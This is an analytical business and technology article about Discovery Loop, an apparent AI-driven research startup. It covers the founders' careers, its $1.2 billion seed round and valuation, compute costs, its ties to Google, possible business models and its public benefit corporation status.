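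But AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein shapes that scientists had determined by experiment over about fifty years and stored in a public database. Ringeisen credits its success to this carefully collected data, and worries that researchers short of money will train AI on whatever poor data they can find. Few of the subproblems in the NAE Grand Challenges have a database like that. For the rest, someone would have to do the experiments before the agents could start, which would bring back the physical bottleneck.

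Solving a subproblem can also do surprisingly little for the larger problem. If solar panels make up a fifth of the price of a rooftop system, agents that halved the cost of the panels would cut the system's price by 10%. The rest of the price covers things like wiring, labour, permits and finding customers, which experiments on materials won't change. The company would do more for the challenge by choosing a subproblem that limits progress, such as the cost of storing electricity overnight. Identifying these subproblems requires people who understand the whole field, and is a large part of what Dean means by taste.

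Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a startup that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are mostly "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. He thinks brute force produces a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. If he is right, thousands of parallel experiments would help less than the founders hope, even in fields where experiments are quick.

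Yet Beam also observes that most Nobel Prizes in biology went to people who connected areas that had been separate. Dean hopes his system will make such connections. According to 刘佳, he expects future models to have something close to doctoral knowledge in many fields at once, which no human researcher can match. A model could make a valuable discovery without running an experiment if, for example, it found that a coating developed for ships could stop a water filter from clogging. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind is less hopeful, and argues in a position paper, *LLMs can't jump*, summarised by DeepTech深科技, that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but cannot yet invent a new way to explain the world, as Einstein did with general relativity. This is a serious limit for fundamental physics, but a much smaller one for Discovery Loop's targets, such as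 cheaper solar cells and cleaner water, which don't need a new theory of that kind.

### No laboratory so far

Neither the August website nor Dean's December post mentions a laboratory or a partner that would run physical experiments. The only partner the company has named is Google, which supplies computing. The unnamed companies that have seen early results might include a drug maker or a chip designer. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR and founded Ringeisen's institute, is an individual investor. The founders can ask her about biology, but her investment doesn't give their agents access to a laboratory.

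Discovery Loop may not need to own a laboratory. Ginkgo now lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment online, see a cost estimate and have its robots run it. An AI agent could in principle order experiments the same way, just as Discovery Loop rents computers from Google. Discovery Loop would still have to pay for every test and wait for the results, and it would depend on Ginkgo's measurements being right.

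pharmaphorum's *Google defectors set up AI-based scientific method company* compares Discovery Loop's plan to the "lab-in-the-loop" approach, in which laboratory results feed back into an AI model that suggests the next tests. This approach is spreading quickly through the drug industry, where other companies are well ahead of Discovery Loop in arranging access to experiments. Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly have announced a joint laboratory worth up to $1 billion over five years. In February 2026, Anthropic announced partnerships with two large biological research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, to have its AI help form hypotheses and design experiments. Discovery Loop would not have this disadvantage in chip design or computer security, where its agents could start with the computers they already use.

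## The founders and the team

Starting with problems that computers can handle also suits the founders, who are all computer scientists. In the launch thread that Jacobs and Dean reprint, Dean wrote that automating research well requires "strong expertise in machine learning as well as large-scale systems", meaning software that lets thousands of machines work together. Ghemawat has spent his career on such systems, Le and Vinyals theirs on machine learning, and Dean has worked on both. *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build* (Dominguez, 2026) reproduces a pitch deck slide that lists three of the founders among the most cited researchers in AI and two among the most cited in distributed systems, with Dean in both groups.

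### Ghemawat and Dean's systems for machines that break

Dean joined Google in 1999 as roughly its thirtieth employee, and Ghemawat arrived the same year. They already knew each other from research labs at the computer maker DEC. In *The Friendship That Made Google Huge* (2018), James Somers describes how they write code together at a single computer. In 2000 they spent days working out why Google could not update its search index, and traced part of the problem to memory chips that were corrupting data. Google ran on cheap machines that often broke, so the two went on to write software that keeps working when machines fail.

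Ghemawat designed the Google File System (2003) with Howard Gobioff and Shun-Tak Leung. It splits files into 64-megabyte pieces and keeps three copies of each piece on different machines, so a broken disk doesn't destroy any data. A year later he and Dean published MapReduce, which lets a programmer use thousands of machines by writing two short functions. For example, one function can list the words on each of a billion web pages, and the other can add up the counts. The system divides the pages among the machines, restarts any task that fails, and starts spare copies of the last few slow tasks. In one of their tests, sorting a terabyte of data took 44% longer without the spare copies.

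Both also worked on Bigtable (2006), which spreads enormous tables of data across many machines, and Spanner (2012), a database that stays consistent across continents by using atomic clocks and GPS to order changes.

The founders are best prepared for this part of the plan. The file system and cluster scheduler that Dean announced in December do jobs that he and Ghemawat have handled before, and a record of every experiment is the kind of table Bigtable stored well. They also know how these systems go wrong. The Google File System kept its list of files in one machine's memory. Huge numbers of small files, like those that agents produce, could overwhelm that machine, and Google eventually replaced the system.

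### From Google Brain to Gemini

In 2011 Dean co-founded Google Brain, a team that built large neural networks, and Le was one of its first members. In 2012 Le led an experiment that trained a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube, using 1,000 machines for three days. One part of the network learned to respond to cats. In the August conversation that 虎嗅网 reported, Dean recalled that making a fairly simple speech model much bigger produced about as much improvement as the whole field had achieved in the previous twenty years.

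Researchers described a model in TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, and the software spread the calculation across whatever chips they had. Dean told Dawn Song that he regrets two decisions about it. The first was not letting researchers run their code line by line from the start. The second was creating a "contrib" folder for outside developers' code, which filled up with five or ten ways of doing the same thing until people couldn't tell which to use. The second lesson may be more useful now, because a thousand agents adding code to a shared system could make the same mess much faster.

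Dean also pushed Google to make its own AI chips. In 2013 Google projected that if people used speech recognition for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. Norman Jouppi led the design of the resulting chip, the TPU. This experience should help Discovery Loop judge whether a slow experiment needs better software or different hardware, although for now it will rent its hardware.

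Le and Vinyals developed sequence-to-sequence learning with Ilya Sutskever in 2014. In this method, one neural network turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second uses the list to write a translation one word at a time. Le then turned to automated model design, beginning with neural architecture search, and would like to try it again with better tools. "It might be that we will discover a different transformer architecture," he told WIRED, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

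A 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, including Le and Dean, describes the kind of advance the company might hope to find. Their mixture-of-experts model used only a few of its parts for each word, and Dean says it needed almost ten times less computing power to train than a conventional one. AlphaEvolve found a 1% saving for Gemini's training, and it would take about 230 successive savings of that size to match the mixture-of-experts reduction.

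Vinyals came to Google after what he calls "a quick email exchange" with Dean. He led AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions in a game. AlphaStar first imitated human games, then trained in a league that included agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. By 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Discovery Loop could use agents in a similar way, to look for flaws in a test before the agents running experiments exploit them. More recently, Vinyals and Dean co-led Gemini, so both know which improvements in small models tend to carry over to large ones, something few people outside the biggest laboratories have had the chance to learn.

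### Who did what

On its website, Discovery Loop credits the four jointly with having "pioneered" or "led the creation of" 23 products, systems and ideas. Hundreds of people built some of these, such as Google Search and Google Translate, so nobody could divide the credit fairly. For most of the others, readers can work out who was involved from the original papers and public job titles.

| Item | Founders with a direct part | Others who led or shared the work |
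|---|---|---|
| Google File System | Ghemawat | Howard Gobioff, Shun-Tak Leung |
| MapReduce | Dean, Ghemawat | |
| Bigtable, Spanner | Dean, Ghemawat | Large engineering teams |
| TensorFlow | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals | Martín Abadi, Rajat Monga and others |
| TPUs | Dean | Norman Jouppi |
| word2vec | Dean | Tomas Mikolov |
| Sequence-to-sequence models | Le, Vinyals | Ilya Sutskever |
| Model distillation | Dean, Vinyals | Geoffrey Hinton |
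| Mixture of experts | Dean, Le | Noam Shazeer |
| Neural architecture search | Le | Barret Zoph |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Le | Jason Wei, Denny Zhou |
| AlphaChip | Dean, Le | Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie |
| AlphaStar | Vinyals | David Silver and others |
| AlphaCode | Vinyals | Yujia Li, David Choi |
| AlphaFold | Vinyals | John Jumper, Demis Hassabis |
| Gemini | Dean, Vinyals | More than 900 authors of the first report |

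The list is mostly fair, but "led" overstates Vinyals's role in AlphaFold. He was one of the 2021 paper's 34 authors, and Jumper and Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize for the work. Because AlphaFold is the most impressive scientific result on the list, a reader might conclude from "led" that Discovery Loop has the people who made it. Jumper went elsewhere; Fortune (2026) reported in June that he was leaving DeepMind and linked his move to Anthropic's plans in biology.

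The founders have worked on other scientific problems, but usually alongside specialists. Vinyals co-wrote *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which describes the kind of network used in Dean's example of a molecular simulation made 300,000 times faster. Dean and Le co-wrote a 2018 paper that used the records of 216,221 hospital patients to predict deaths and readmissions, and several of their co-authors were doctors.

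As far as their public careers show, none of the founders has run a chemistry laboratory, taken a drug through clinical trials or designed a water plant. They would need materials scientists, biologists, robotics engineers and people who know how regulators judge evidence. These specialists would have to join early, because someone who joins only to check results can't stop the agents from spending months on the wrong subproblem.

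Dean does have contacts in some of these fields through his investments. Fortune (2025) counted 37 AI startups that he had personally backed in two years, including Profluent Bio and Latent Labs, which use AI to design proteins. Another, Sakana AI, is also trying to automate AI research. Some of these startups may turn out to be competitors.

### Thirty-nine hires in four months

Dean writes that the company received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch and held more than 400 interviews before it had an office, mostly at a favourite café. By December 2 it had 43 people, including the four founders, so it had hired 39 people in 119 days, or about one every three days. If each interview was with a different person, at most about one in ten was hired. If each interview took an hour and the founders split them equally without help, each founder would have spent two and a half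 working weeks interviewing.

Dean says the company looks for people who "collaborate rather than compete", can work on a wide variety of problems and believe in the mission. The second criterion favours generalists, which makes sense while the work is mostly machine learning and infrastructure. Someone who has spent fifteen years on desalination membranes might not look like a generalist, but the company may need that person later.

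He describes a team of programmers and AI researchers, some of them veterans and others early in their careers. Many have founded companies or led important projects, and several won medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. He doesn't mention any chemists, biologists or physicists, though the team may include some.

Three of the 43 hold the ACM Prize in Computing, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives for early and mid-career work. Dean and Stanciuc both report this figure without naming the winners, but Dean and Ghemawat won the prize together in 2012, when it had a different name. Le and Vinyals have not won it, so the third winner must be someone the company hired. Two of the three were there from the start, but readers could easily take the figure as a sign of whom the company has attracted.

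### The bet on a small team

Discovery Loop wants a "lean, in-person team", which is a big change for Dean. According to the pitch deck that Dominguez describes, Dean ran Google Brain when it had about 600 people and later led research and AI teams of about 4,400. If every manager at Google had eight direct reports, most of those 4,400 people would have been four levels below him, whereas in a team of 43 nobody would need to be more than two levels below him.

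Some evidence suggests that small teams are better at producing new ideas. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. A work counted as disruptive if later work cited it without also citing the work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Working in one place may also help. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) found that teams whose members were in different cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams who worked together. Neither result proves that size or distance was the cause, since ambitious new ideas may attract different kinds of teams.

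The founders' own work fits the pattern. MapReduce had two authors, and sequence-to-sequence learning and distillation had three each, whereas AlphaFold needed dozens of people and Gemini hundreds. But the small groups also relied on people who weren't listed as authors. Two people could write MapReduce at Google because many others ran the data centres and the business that paid for them. Discovery Loop is betting that rented computers and AI agents can now provide much of that support. This is plausible for writing and testing code, but less so for running trials or persuading a hospital to change its procedures. The team would therefore probably have to grow, or rely heavily on partners, when it moves beyond software.

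Dean's claim of tenfold productivity would be the best evidence for staying small if he explained how he measured it. Until he does, the strongest argument is that a company with no customers has little need for thousands of employees.

### Whether the founders are reason enough to invest

The Next Web reports that Vinod Khosla, whose firm co-led the seed round, thinks backing these four could produce something "larger than the impact that Google had". In August there was little to judge besides the founders. The hedge fund news site HedgeCo, in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), describes the round as "priced on the pedigree" and says the commercial plans are still undefined.

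Khosla has an obvious interest in promoting the company, but his confidence in the founders is reasonable. All four have repeatedly built things that other engineers went on to use, across databases, chips, translation and language models. That record is harder to attribute to luck than the single success many founders have. They have also worked together for between 14 and 30 years, so they are unlikely to fall out in their first crisis.

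The comparison with Google goes too far. Dean and Ghemawat's systems helped Google to grow, but the company became rich by selling advertisements next to search results, which took people who understood auctions, advertisers and sales. The founders have far more experience of building technology than of selling it. Their record supports a bet that they can build an excellent research system, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a drug company will pay for it.

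A company that investors value for its people is vulnerable when those people leave. One slide in the pitch deck lists former members of the founders' teams who went on to start companies, including founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Dominguez takes this as proof that the founders train people well, which it is, but it also shows that Google failed to keep those people. Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders are also on the slide, has lost people too. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in January that three members of its founding team were returning to OpenAI, when investors valued the lab at $12 billion. One was Barret Zoph, Le's co-author on the first architecture search.

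Discovery Loop's founders seem less likely to leave because they stayed at Google for so long, although Stanciuc notes that Vinyals has also joined a new venture fund started by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The greater risk is probably that some of the other 39 will leave, since they will get offers from far larger companies. Losing three of them would cut the company's staff by 7%, and could do much more harm if one was the only person who fully understood the file system.

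## The money, the computing power and how they will be used

The seed round gives Discovery Loop money to compete for such people and for the chips they need. Dean says it raised $1.2 billion and was "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more than the company took. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet joined. Dean had already named all six investors in the August thread that Jacobs reprinted. He expected then to close the round within a few weeks, but the announcement came almost four months later.

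More than 200 individuals also invested. Dean names seven: the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist John Hennessy, the self-driving car researcher Raquel Urtasun, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Dean doesn't say how much any of them invested. If the average were $250,000, 200 people would have supplied $50 million, about 4% of the total, so the firms probably supplied nearly all of it.

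Many of these prominent investors already had ties to the founders or to each other. Kleiner Perkins backed Google in 1999, when John Doerr and Vinod Khosla were both partners at the firm. Hennessy became Alphabet's chairman in 2018, Hinton and Cerf both worked at Google for years, and Li joined Radical Ventures as a scientific partner in 2023. They know the founders' abilities much better than a stranger would, so their confidence is some evidence of those abilities. It is weaker evidence about the plan, since most of them would probably have backed these four people in almost any venture.

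### What investors think it is worth

The company has not disclosed its valuation, which is the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their shares. Stanciuc cites an August Business Insider report that Discovery Loop was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. At a $10 billion valuation, the new investors would own 10.7% of the company if that figure excluded their money ($1.2 billion of $11.2 billion), or 12% if it included it.

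In a forecast from mid-November, FutureSearch (2026) mentions a report that the company was seeking a much higher valuation, $50 billion, but cites only a headline for it and adds that nobody had confirmed either figure. The lower figure is the better guess for the seed round, because investors usually settle the price when they agree to lead, and the founders had chosen their lead investors by August 5. If the report is right, the $50 billion was more likely an asking price for the next round.

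The valuations startups seek often come down, too. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, and Reuters reported a few months later that it was discussing a new round at roughly $50 billion. FutureSearch puts the valuation the company eventually got at about $45 billion.

Discovery Loop's round is one of several very large seed rounds for AI laboratories with famous founders. LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, according to PixelMind AI's *Ex-DeepMind Star David Silver Raises Record $1.1B Seed*. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence, whose aims are closest to Discovery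 Loop's, raised $650 million in early funding, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

| Company | Raised | Valuation including the new money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | $12 billion | 17% |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | $10 billion to $11.2 billion (reported talks) | 11–12% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 22% |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | $4.5 billion | 23% |
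| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | $4.65 billion | 14% |

The table assumes that the published valuations of Thinking Machines and Recursive include the new money. On these figures, Discovery Loop raised slightly more than AMI Labs but gave up about half as large a share of the company. The amount raised is therefore fairly ordinary for this small group, but the valuation is unusual, if Business Insider reported it correctly.

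Investors have committed far more money to companies only slightly further along than Discovery Loop. Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos leads with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj, raised $12 billion in June to change how companies design and make physical products such as jet engines, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). It has ten times Discovery Loop's money to work on some of the same engineering problems.

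Sacra's *Investors Underwrite Frontier AI Teams* says that investors in huge seed rounds are paying for a chance to assemble an elite laboratory, hire scarce researchers and buy enough compute before competitors pull ahead. This explanation is reasonable, but investing this way concentrates their risk. A traditional seed investor puts a small sum into each of many companies and expects most to fail. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* points out that a round this large ties much more of the lead investors' funds to a single outcome.

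### Where $1.2 billion could go

Dean says the money will go toward assembling the team and rapidly pursuing the company's mission. He adds that the company gives its staff "the right compute resources" and the freedom to build quickly. He does not say how much will go to people and how much to machines, or how long the money should last, and the company has published no budget.

Salaries alone would use up the $1.2 billion slowly. If each of the 43 employees cost $1 million a year in cash, the money would last 28 years. A team of 200 at the same cost would take six years to spend it.

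Discovery Loop can also pay people in shares. At a valuation of $10 billion, 0.1% of the company is worth $10 million on paper, so it can compete with a large company's offer without spending much cash. This only works while employees believe the valuation, and a high valuation makes it harder to attract them, because shares granted at a $10 billion valuation have less room to rise than shares granted at $4 billion.

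Most of the money will therefore almost certainly go to compute, both for running the agents and for their experiments. If each agent uses $10 of compute an hour to read, think and write code, a thousand agents working around the clock would cost about $88 million a year, excluding the cost of training any models.

### How many chips that would rent

The number of chips a company can rent for a year is

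chips = compute budget / (hourly price × 8,760)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose Discovery Loop spent half its money, $600 million, on chips in one year, at an assumed price of $3 an hour for each. It could rent about 22,800 of them. The real price depends on the type of chip, the length of the contract and any discount from Google. At $2 an hour the same budget would rent about 34,200 chips, and at $6 about 11,400. Spreading the $600 million over three years at $3 an hour would leave about 7,600 chips at a time.

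This is plenty for small experiments. One that needs eight chips for ten hours would cost $240, so $600 million would pay for 2.5 million of them, with about 2,850 running at once. Discovery Loop can therefore afford the "thousands of experiments" in parallel that it promises on its website, if they are small.

The budget would cover few large tests. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost $65 million, so nine such runs would use nearly all of it. A run of the same length on 100,000 chips would cost $648 million, which is more than the whole budget. The company could therefore find a promising training method with small models but be unable to check that it works at the largest scale, where it would be worth the most. It would need either a bigger laboratory to run the test or much more money.

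The leading laboratories don't have this problem to the same degree. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion for research and development. The research and development spending alone is more than eight times the $600 million in the example, and OpenAI's spending has grown a lot since. Dean's claim to match the scale of much larger organisations may well be true of many large companies and universities, but it is hard to believe of OpenAI or Google.

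It looks more plausible if he was thinking of compute per person. A budget of $600 million a year would give each of the 43 employees about $14 million of compute. A laboratory that spent $5 billion a year on compute and employed 2,000 people would have $2.5 million for each of them, and would have to decide whose experiments went first. A researcher at Discovery Loop might well be able to try more ideas than she could at a laboratory with eight times the compute.

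The same arithmetic shows why a small company might write its own cluster scheduler. If rented chips do useful work 60% of the time and better scheduling raises this to 80%, the company gets a third more computing from the same machines. On a $600 million budget, the extra computing is worth $200 million, far more than the salaries of the people who wrote the scheduler.

If the company spent $600 million a year on compute and $50 million on everything else, it would run out of money after about 22 months. It could spend more slowly, but it would give up some of the advantage it raised the money for. A second funding round in 2027 or 2028 seems likely unless customers start paying before then.

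### Google as investor, supplier and partner

According to the August post by Pichai and Hassabis, Google is Discovery Loop's founding investor, its cloud supplier and its partner on the research framework and "related infrastructure advances". GeekWire adds that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year, which runs to August 2027. Google also competes with Discovery Loop through AlphaEvolve.

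Neither company has said how much Google invested or what Discovery Loop pays for the computing. Google might charge the normal price, give a discount, or provide the machines in exchange for shares. In the last case, part of the $1.2 billion could be credits for Google's cloud instead of cash. If, say, $300 million were credits, Discovery Loop would have $900 million in cash, and it could not use the credits to pay staff, rent chips elsewhere or order laboratory tests.

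Even an investment entirely in cash could have a similar effect. If Google invested $300 million and Discovery Loop spent $300 million on Google's cloud, the money would return to Google. Google would have exchanged computing time for shares, and would report the payments as cloud revenue. Such arrangements are common in AI; Google, for instance, owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips. They suit a young company that needs computing power immediately, but they make the size of a funding round a poor measure of how much the company is free to spend.

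The founders get cheap machines from Google and could start work within days, because they know its chips and data centres better than almost any other customer. The disadvantage is that Discovery Loop would depend on one supplier. If it writes its training code for Google's TPUs, it might have to rewrite some of it to use Nvidia chips at another cloud company. Its own file system and scheduler could make a move easier if the team designs them to run on other companies' machines.

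The joint framework might be the most valuable part of the deal for Google. Google does far more computing than Discovery Loop could afford with its seed money, so a method that saves the startup a few million dollars might save Google hundreds of millions. A 1% saving on every $10 billion of computing is $100 million. This would be a good reason for Google to support four people it had reportedly tried to keep.

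Who benefits from the joint work depends on who owns it, and neither company has said who will. If both may use it freely, Discovery Loop could still sell improvements to Google's competitors. If Google owns it or has the first right to use it, OpenAI or Amazon might hesitate to buy a system that could not run without Google's software. Pichai also doesn't define the framework in his message. If it is an open-source library like TensorFlow, ownership would matter much less.

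Google also took part in Ineffable Intelligence's seed round, and GV, its venture capital arm, co-led the funding of Recursive Superintelligence. It therefore has a stake in at least three young laboratories that could threaten its own research. Google may be supporting Discovery Loop without expecting the plan to work, since a company of its size can easily afford a share in each serious attempt, which protects it if it misjudges which one will succeed.

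### How the company might earn money

Discovery Loop has not announced a product, a price or a paying customer. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* cites TechCrunch as saying that Dean gave few details about what the company intends to sell. The company plans to be its own first customer, which partly explains this, since it won't be selling anything at first. The companies that have seen early results may become customers, but Dean doesn't say that any of them has agreed to pay.

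The simplest business would be to sell what the agents can do now, such as making a customer's models cheaper to train. Suppose a customer spends $100 million a year on training and the agents cut this by 10%. If Discovery Loop kept a fifth of the $10 million saving, it would earn $2 million a year. It would need 325 such customers to cover annual costs of $650 million, and there probably aren't that many companies with training budgets that large.

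A laboratory that spent $5 billion a year would be worth fifty times as much to Discovery Loop. But there are only a few such laboratories, they have their own agents, and they would have to show a competitor some of their most valuable code. Google is the obvious exception because it already works with Discovery Loop, though it may get the benefit through the joint framework without paying.

Discovery Loop could instead rent out the whole system, so that a chip designer or battery maker could run experiments on its own problems. This fits Dean's description of systems that "enable researchers and engineers" and would reach far more customers. But the company would have to support people who use the software in ways its builders didn't expect, which takes a larger team than the founders want. Customers would also compare the price with the combined cost of an ordinary coding agent from Anthropic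 or OpenAI and a few months of their own engineers' time.

The company could also keep its discoveries and earn money from patents. This would suit a small team, but the income would arrive late. If the agents began work on a drug in 2028 and it took twelve years to develop, it would reach patients in about 2040. A 5% royalty on annual sales of $1 billion would bring in $50 million a year, less than one month of the costs in the example above. A new chip design or a faster algorithm would pay sooner, although competitors can often work around a patent on software.

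Renting out the system seems to fit the plan best, because the same software could serve machine learning first and other fields later. It may take a couple of years to find out whether anyone will pay enough. Investors who want ten times their money from a valuation of $11.2 billion need the company to become worth $112 billion, or more if it issues new shares. Cutting other companies' training bills is unlikely to make it worth that much. The investors are presumably betting that the agents will eventually do research nobody else can do.

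### What the public benefit structure requires

Discovery Loop's investors bought shares in a public benefit corporation, which need not put their profits first. Delaware law requires such a company to name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

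Discovery Loop publicly describes its purpose in very general terms. Dean writes that the company wants people everywhere to benefit from science and technology much sooner, and the website refers to technology that improves people's lives worldwide. Neither source includes the legally binding wording, which is in the certificate. If that wording is equally broad, almost any business the company chose would qualify. A faster way to train advertising models would count as progress in machine learning, and so would a method that helped a laboratory build dangerous AI sooner.

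The law also gives directors wide discretion over how they set the balance. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. They don't have to give the public benefit any particular weight. If they put 1% of the company's compute into water research and 99% into making AI training cheaper, a court would be very unlikely to object.

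Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At a valuation of $11.2 billion, 2% is worth $224 million. If the 200 individual investors had put in $500,000 each, they would together hold less than half of that. A patient or a town without clean water could not sue, however badly the company neglected its founding purpose. In practice, enforcement is up to the founders and the largest investors, who also have the most to gain from profits.

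The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, so the first report should be due by about the summer of 2028. Delaware does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it, though a company can write both duties into its certificate. Shareholders can vote to give up the public benefit status. This required a two-thirds majority until 2020, but a simple majority is now normally enough. Elon Musk's xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, dropped the status in 2024, and the public learned of it only the following year.

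The structure permits good behaviour more than it compels it. Suppose the agents found a cheap design for a water filter, and the directors wanted to give it away instead of selling it to the highest bidder. In an ordinary company, a shareholder might argue that they were wasting an asset. Here the directors could reply that the law required them to consider people who need clean water. They would have the same protection if they delayed a profitable system because they were not sure it was safe.

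Discovery Loop's status as a public benefit corporation could matter most if someone tried to buy the company. FutureSearch sees a real possibility that a larger firm will absorb it mainly to hire its staff. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to accept a lower offer from a buyer who would continue the research, or to refuse to sell. But they aren't obliged to do either, and investors who paid a high price would press them to sell to the highest bidder.

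Anthropic, also a Delaware public benefit corporation, goes further by giving a separate trust the power to elect directors. The trust's members own no shares in the company. Discovery Loop has announced nothing similar, and neither its website nor Dean's post lists its board members or describes how the founders and investors divide the votes. For now, the company's commitment to the public depends mainly on what the four founders want and whether they keep control as they raise more money.
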